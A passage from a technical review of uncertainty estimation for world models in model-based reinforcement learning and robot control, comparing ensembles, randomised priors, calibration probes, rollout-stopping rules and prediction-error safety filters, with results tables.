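| Random | 0.134 / 0.217 | 0.377 / 0.190 | 31.3 / 32.0 |
| Medium | 0.056 / 0.233 | 0.112 / 0.143 | 67.0 / 14.1 |
| Mixed | 0.065 / 0.190 | 0.141 / 0.115 | 70.6 / 29.0 |
| Medium-expert | 0.059 / 0.227 | 0.160 / 0.108 | 64.2 / 32.1 |

The autoregressive model was better calibrated at one step on every dataset but worse at ten steps on three of the four. It still produced much better policies on three datasets, which fits the view that a penalty only has to cover the error each step adds.

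The ensemble's error bars were too wide here, whereas RWM-U's were far too narrow. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member's variance was already right, so adding the spread of the members' means made the total too large. An engineer therefore needs to check whether an ensemble is overconfident before widening its error bars.

The evidence covers one robot with an 11-dimensional state and three seeds per dataset, and the scores are for the best policy found during training, as judged by true return. MOReL, which uses an ensemble, scored 95.4 on the medium data in its own paper. The autoregressive method also slows as the state grows, because it runs a separate network for each coordinate in sequence. ANYmal D would need 45 networks, and a frame in DINO-WM would need 98,304. Likelihood training does not force a single model's variance to rise where data are missing, so a model that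 is well calibrated on held-out recordings can still be overconfident once a policy leaves the recorded data.

### Restoring disagreement where there are no data

In the linear model that Young analysed, weight decay removes the disagreement between ensemble members in directions that the data do not cover. *Randomised prior functions* put it back. Each member predicts

fᵢ(x) + b pᵢ(x)

where pᵢ is a network with fixed random weights and b is a constant. Training changes only fᵢ, so that the sum fits the data. In a direction without data, weight decay pulls fᵢ to zero but cannot alter pᵢ. If the fixed weights have standard deviation α, the variance among members at input x is b²α²‖Px‖², where Px is again the part of x in the untested directions.

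An *epistemic neural network* produces a similar spread without a full ensemble. It takes a random number or vector z as an extra input, and different values of z give different predictions for the same state and action. The z input can go into a small add-on that also takes an ordinary network's features as input. This design requires far less computation than five complete models.

The constant b, like α in an ordinary ensemble, sets the size of the disagreement, so both methods still need calibration. An add-on is also vulnerable to feature collapse in the network it takes its input from. Random priors can avoid this problem if they take the raw state as input. The argument for both methods here is based on the linear model. In a real network, the predictions could still agree on a wrong answer if they all extrapolate in much the same way.

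Another option is to measure how familiar a situation is instead of comparing predictions. In *Improving Model-Based Control and Active Exploration with Reconstruction Uncertainty Optimization*, Di Palo and Valpola (2018) trained an autoencoder on short stretches of recorded states and actions. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and the reconstruction error is usually larger for unfamiliar stretches. The planner avoids such stretches, and the robot can keep following a plan until the error passes a threshold.

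Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, tested a related penalty on HalfCheetah with three PETS models, each trained for 300 episodes. The average return rose from 10,955 to 12,967, but the standard deviations were about 3,000. The benefit was clearer with a gradient-based planner, which failed completely without the penalty, sending the simulator into unstable states, and reached 12,796 with it.

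Familiarity is only a rough guide to error, and adding it to disagreement did not help on the new models that Vakalis tested.

### A confidence probe for video models

Training several copies of a video model with billions of parameters is seldom practical. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces C3, a method that instead trains a small network, called a probe, to estimate where one model's predictions are wrong. The probe reads the video model's internal features and outputs the probability q that the error in each small part of the predicted latent frame is below a threshold ε.

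During training, the true frame determines whether each part was accurate (y = 1) or not (y = 0). One version of the probe minimises the *Brier score*, (q − y)². If a part is accurate with probability p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the expected score is lowest when q = p. With p = 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for an answer of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5, and 0.30 for 1. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*, but the sampled loss in RWM-U's code is not strictly proper.

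Mei and colleagues measure the *expected calibration error* by grouping predictions with similar confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its predictions that were accurate. On DROID, a varied collection of robot-arm recordings with several camera views, this error was 0.073 and the largest gap in any group was 0.174. On Bridge, recorded with a smaller arm, the WidowX 250, three versions of the probe were well calibrated, and the best calibrated of them used a single fixed ε.

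They also tested C3 on a real WidowX arm in a toy kitchen. They changed the background, lighting, clutter, target object or appearance of the gripper, and recorded ten trajectories for each change. The expected calibration error was 0.100, only slightly higher than on DROID, and the largest gap was 0.171. In the examples they show, the probe marked places where the model had added objects that weren't there or changed the colours of objects.

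All five changes mainly affect the camera images. Mei and colleagues chose gripper attachments that did not noticeably alter the robot's dynamics. C3's only inputs are the starting image, the actions and the model's features, so a heavier object that looks the same would not affect its output. Its theoretical guarantee covers only data similar to the training data.

Confidence was well calibrated but not strongly correlated with error. On Bridge, the correlation was −0.37 for the probe with a fixed threshold and −0.17 for the version that accepts any ε. On DROID it was −0.15. In a separate comparison, Mei and colleagues generated several videos from the same model and used their variance as the uncertainty estimate. The variance had a correlation of 0.42 with error, compared with −0.36 for C3, so it ranked errors slightly better but required much more computation.

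Calibration also depended on how the probe's outputs were generated. The expected calibration error rose to about 0.33 when Mei and colleagues generated the confidence maps with diffusion forcing, which adds different amounts of noise to different frames.

### Doubt that accumulates along a rollout

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, change the output layer of a Dreamer-style model so that it separates the prediction from the amount of evidence behind it. Their method, LucidWM, works with latent states made of categories. For each category the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence. If the total is S, the doubt is

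u = W / (W + S)

with W = 2. Evidence of 198 gives a doubt of 0.01, while evidence of 2 gives 0.5. An extra training term pulls all evidence towards zero, so that it should stay high only where recorded transitions support it.

LucidWM gives each step a trust of roughly 1 − u and multiplies these values along a rollout. Ten steps with a trust of 0.9 each leave a total trust of 0.35, which limits how much later predicted rewards count. Total trust can never recover, even if the rollout jumps from an unfamiliar state to a familiar one, where u may be low. RWM-U's penalty does not carry over uncertainty from earlier steps.

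In the reported tests, LucidWM raised an alarm before each of 20 falls by a simulated walker, while prediction entropy raised none. In a navigation task, acting on trust cut the steps to the goal from 362 to 190. The method needs no extra parameters or passes through the network. However, it can carry forward only doubt that it measured at some step. If doubt stayed as low as disagreement did in the rollouts that Berger and colleagues started from familiar states, multiplying it would not help.

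### Using the signal only to decide when to stop

Some methods use uncertainty only to end a rollout, not as a penalty. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) proposes MACURA, which starts each rollout from a recorded state and continues until the ensemble's disagreement passes a limit. Rollouts can therefore be long where the model has plenty of data and short elsewhere, whereas MBPO gives them all the same length.

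MACURA compares every pair of ensemble members using a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, this version equals d²/(8σ²), so it depends on the members' predicted variances as well as on the distance between their means. When d is 0.2, it equals 0.5 if σ is 0.1 and 50 if σ is 0.01. If the predicted variances collapsed towards zero, as RWM-U's did, almost every rollout would stop immediately.

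Infoprop also changes how the rollout proceeds. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that PETS-style particles spread too widely because the sampling adds the model's ignorance to the environment's randomness. For one coordinate, let v be the aleatoric variance and w the variance among the members' means. A particle's next state has variance v + w. Infoprop treats that sample as a noisy measurement of the real next state and infers what the real state might be. The states it generates have variance v, and the inference leaves an uncertainty of

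vw / (v + w)

With v = 0.01 and w = 0.03, the particles have a variance of 0.04, Infoprop's states have a variance of 0.01, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.0075. Infoprop converts this remaining uncertainty into entropy and sums it along the rollout. It stops the rollout when either a single step or the steps so far have lost too much information, so it can limit a long series of small errors that a one-step threshold would miss.

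The remaining uncertainty can never exceed v, so if the variance outputs collapsed, Infoprop would register almost no loss, however much the members disagreed. Infoprop also assumes that the average prediction has no systematic error wherever it uses the model. Removing the members' disagreement does not correct a mistake they all share.

Both studies report better results than earlier methods of the same kind on standard simulated robots, and Infoprop also allowed substantially longer rollouts. The agents in these studies keep collecting data, which can correct a badly placed limit. In offline learning, where the agent collects no new data, stopping rollouts early can do harm, as it did in NEUBAY.

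Zymla and colleagues apply a stopping rule to the training of the dynamics model itself. They rebuilt RWM-U's training so that each practice rollout ends once disagreement passes a threshold, with a minimum of four steps and a maximum of 32. After a warm-up phase, they set the threshold to the typical disagreement two steps ahead. As the model improves, disagreement falls and the rollouts lengthen. The table gives averages over three seeds on ANYmal D, with errors in units of each coordinate's standard deviation.

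| Training schedule | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Rollout steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Rebuilt RWM-U | 0.321 | 0.419 | 4,800 |
| Adaptive stopping | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The adaptive schedule needed 72% fewer rollout steps than the fixed 32-step schedule to reach the same accuracy, and it had the lowest error over 160 steps. The eight-step schedule needed 66% fewer, so most of the saving came from shortening the rollouts rather than adapting their length.

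Zymla and colleagues then recorded the rollout lengths that the adaptive method had used and repeated the training with those lengths but no uncertainty signal. Accuracy differed by no more than the variation between seeds. Disagreement had therefore helped only by producing a good schedule of rollout lengths, which someone who already knew it could have set in advance.

The better predictions did not clearly improve the policy. Zymla and colleagues trained walking policies in simulation with an uncertainty penalty and saw no clear difference between the adaptive and fixed-horizon models. With both models, a larger penalty weight narrowed the gap between predicted and simulated returns.

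The choice of estimator also mattered. When dropout replaced the ensemble, the rollouts stayed at the four-step minimum at dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.4. They lengthened only at 0.8, where the predictions were less accurate than the ensemble's.

### Comparing predictions with what arrives

Unlike any of the estimates so far, the distance between each prediction and the next observation can respond to a change in the dynamics that leaves the model's inputs unchanged, as it did on the slippery floor in Khan and Šiljak.

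*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) tried this on a 600-gram quadcopter flying around the corners of a square. In simulation, the error in the predicted observations stayed low for 240 steps, then jumped when an external force struck the drone. The real drone showed a similar jump, but its vertical speed also differed from the prediction throughout the flight, probably because it climbed more slowly than the simulated one. An alarm threshold chosen in simulation would have to allow for this persistent mismatch.

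A *latent safety filter* learns a value V(z), the worst safety margin the robot would meet after latent state z if it then followed the safest policy available. A negative value means the model predicts an unavoidable failure. The filter leaves the robot's normal policy in control as long as V at the predicted next state is above a threshold, and otherwise switches to a safety policy.

The filter learns V inside the world model, so it inherits the model's errors. The version by Seo and colleagues also avoids high ensemble disagreement, so it relies on disagreement to detect those errors.

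Cao and Bansal use the observed error instead. At each step, their filter

1. measures the distance eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖ between the latent state inferred from the new image and the one the model had predicted,
2. uses adaptive conformal inference on recent distances to set a radius,
3. searches within that radius of the next predicted state for the lowest value of V, and
4. switches to the safety policy if that lowest value is at or below the threshold.

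When the model has been accurate, the radius is small and the filter seldom interferes. In the simulated car's slippery zone, the radius grew in time for the filter to steer the car away from the obstacle. Another filter, ACoFi, monitors the gap between the learned value and its training target. This gap stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because both were computed from the same wrong model.

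Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a simulated arm that had to carry a globe past a vase. It had the fewest failures under the model's ordinary errors. When they also mismatched the time steps or delayed the images, their filter completed the task most often. The filter by Seo and colleagues had fewer failures under those added errors, but it frequently stalled.

In the hardware test's 480 runs, a robot arm working with a dustpan and a tomato replayed recorded actions until a filter intervened. When the images were ten steps old, Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best rival method. Their filter took 39.6 milliseconds per step and the others took 17 to 18, all within the 67 milliseconds available. The test did not measure whether the robot could have finished its task after an intervention.

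The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Cao and Bansal cap the radius because a very large one would include latent states that don't correspond to any physical state. With the cap, the guarantee again requires exchangeability, now between whole trajectories. Under the hardware settings, the theorem gives a probability of at least 75% that the error exceeds the radius on no more than 45% of steps, plus the 17/T allowance. Recovery manoeuvres missing from the calibration data can invalidate even this bound, and the method doesn't guarantee safety with or without the cap.

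The main drawback is the delay. At 15 steps per second, a hand moving at one metre per second travels almost seven centimetres before the next image arrives. If the first wrong prediction concerns a collision, the warning comes too late to prevent it. The signal also cannot distinguish gaps in what the model has learned from chance. In one hardware run, it rose sharply because the tomato bounced unpredictably in the pan. Since the radius depends on past errors, it is the same for every plan the robot considers next and does not identify which plan relies on the worst predictions.

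Better sensors can make comparisons between predictions and observations more informative. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system called FAWAM that predicts the forces at a robot's gripper, so contact errors can be measured even when the image looks right. It also describes Feedback World Model, which uses each new observation to correct the model's state before the next prediction.

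A detector that checked the prediction before the step would avoid the delay. *MEND* (2026) scores the predicted latent state and can shift its suspicious parts towards valid ones. This could catch a state that looks impossible. It is less suited to catching plausible but wrong predictions, such as an image of a car that has jumped from a forbidden area to a safe spot nearby.

### The repairs side by side

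"Size" in the table means agreement between the estimate and the actual error, and "horizon" means error that builds up during a rollout.

| Repair | Ranking | Size | Horizon | Changed dynamics | Extra computation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Little effect | Yes, on average near the held-out data | Only with a correction for each horizon | Only after refitting | Very small | HalfCheetah with half the data |
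| Conformal limits | No | Yes, if scores are exchangeable | Yes, if the score covers whole rollouts | Adaptive version only, after errors arrive | Very small | Proofs |
| Autoregressive model | Not measured | Yes, at one step | No | No | One network per coordinate, run in order | Hopper, three seeds |
| Randomised priors, epistemic networks | Yes, where data are missing | No | No | No | Fixed networks or a small add-on | Argument from a linear model |
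| C3 probe | Weakly | Yes, as a probability | Not shown | No | One small network | DROID, Bridge and 50 real trajectories |
| LucidWM | Yes, in the reported tests | Not shown | Yes, if some step raises doubt | Only if the inputs change | None | 20 simulated falls, one navigation task |
| MACURA, Infoprop | No | No | Limits it by stopping | No | Small, given an ensemble | Standard simulated robots |
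| Adaptive stopping in model training | No | No | Reduces the error itself | No | 72% fewer rollout steps | ANYmal D data, no clear policy gain |
| Observed-error filter | No | Yes, from recent errors | No | Yes, one step late | About 22 ms per step | 480 runs on a real arm |
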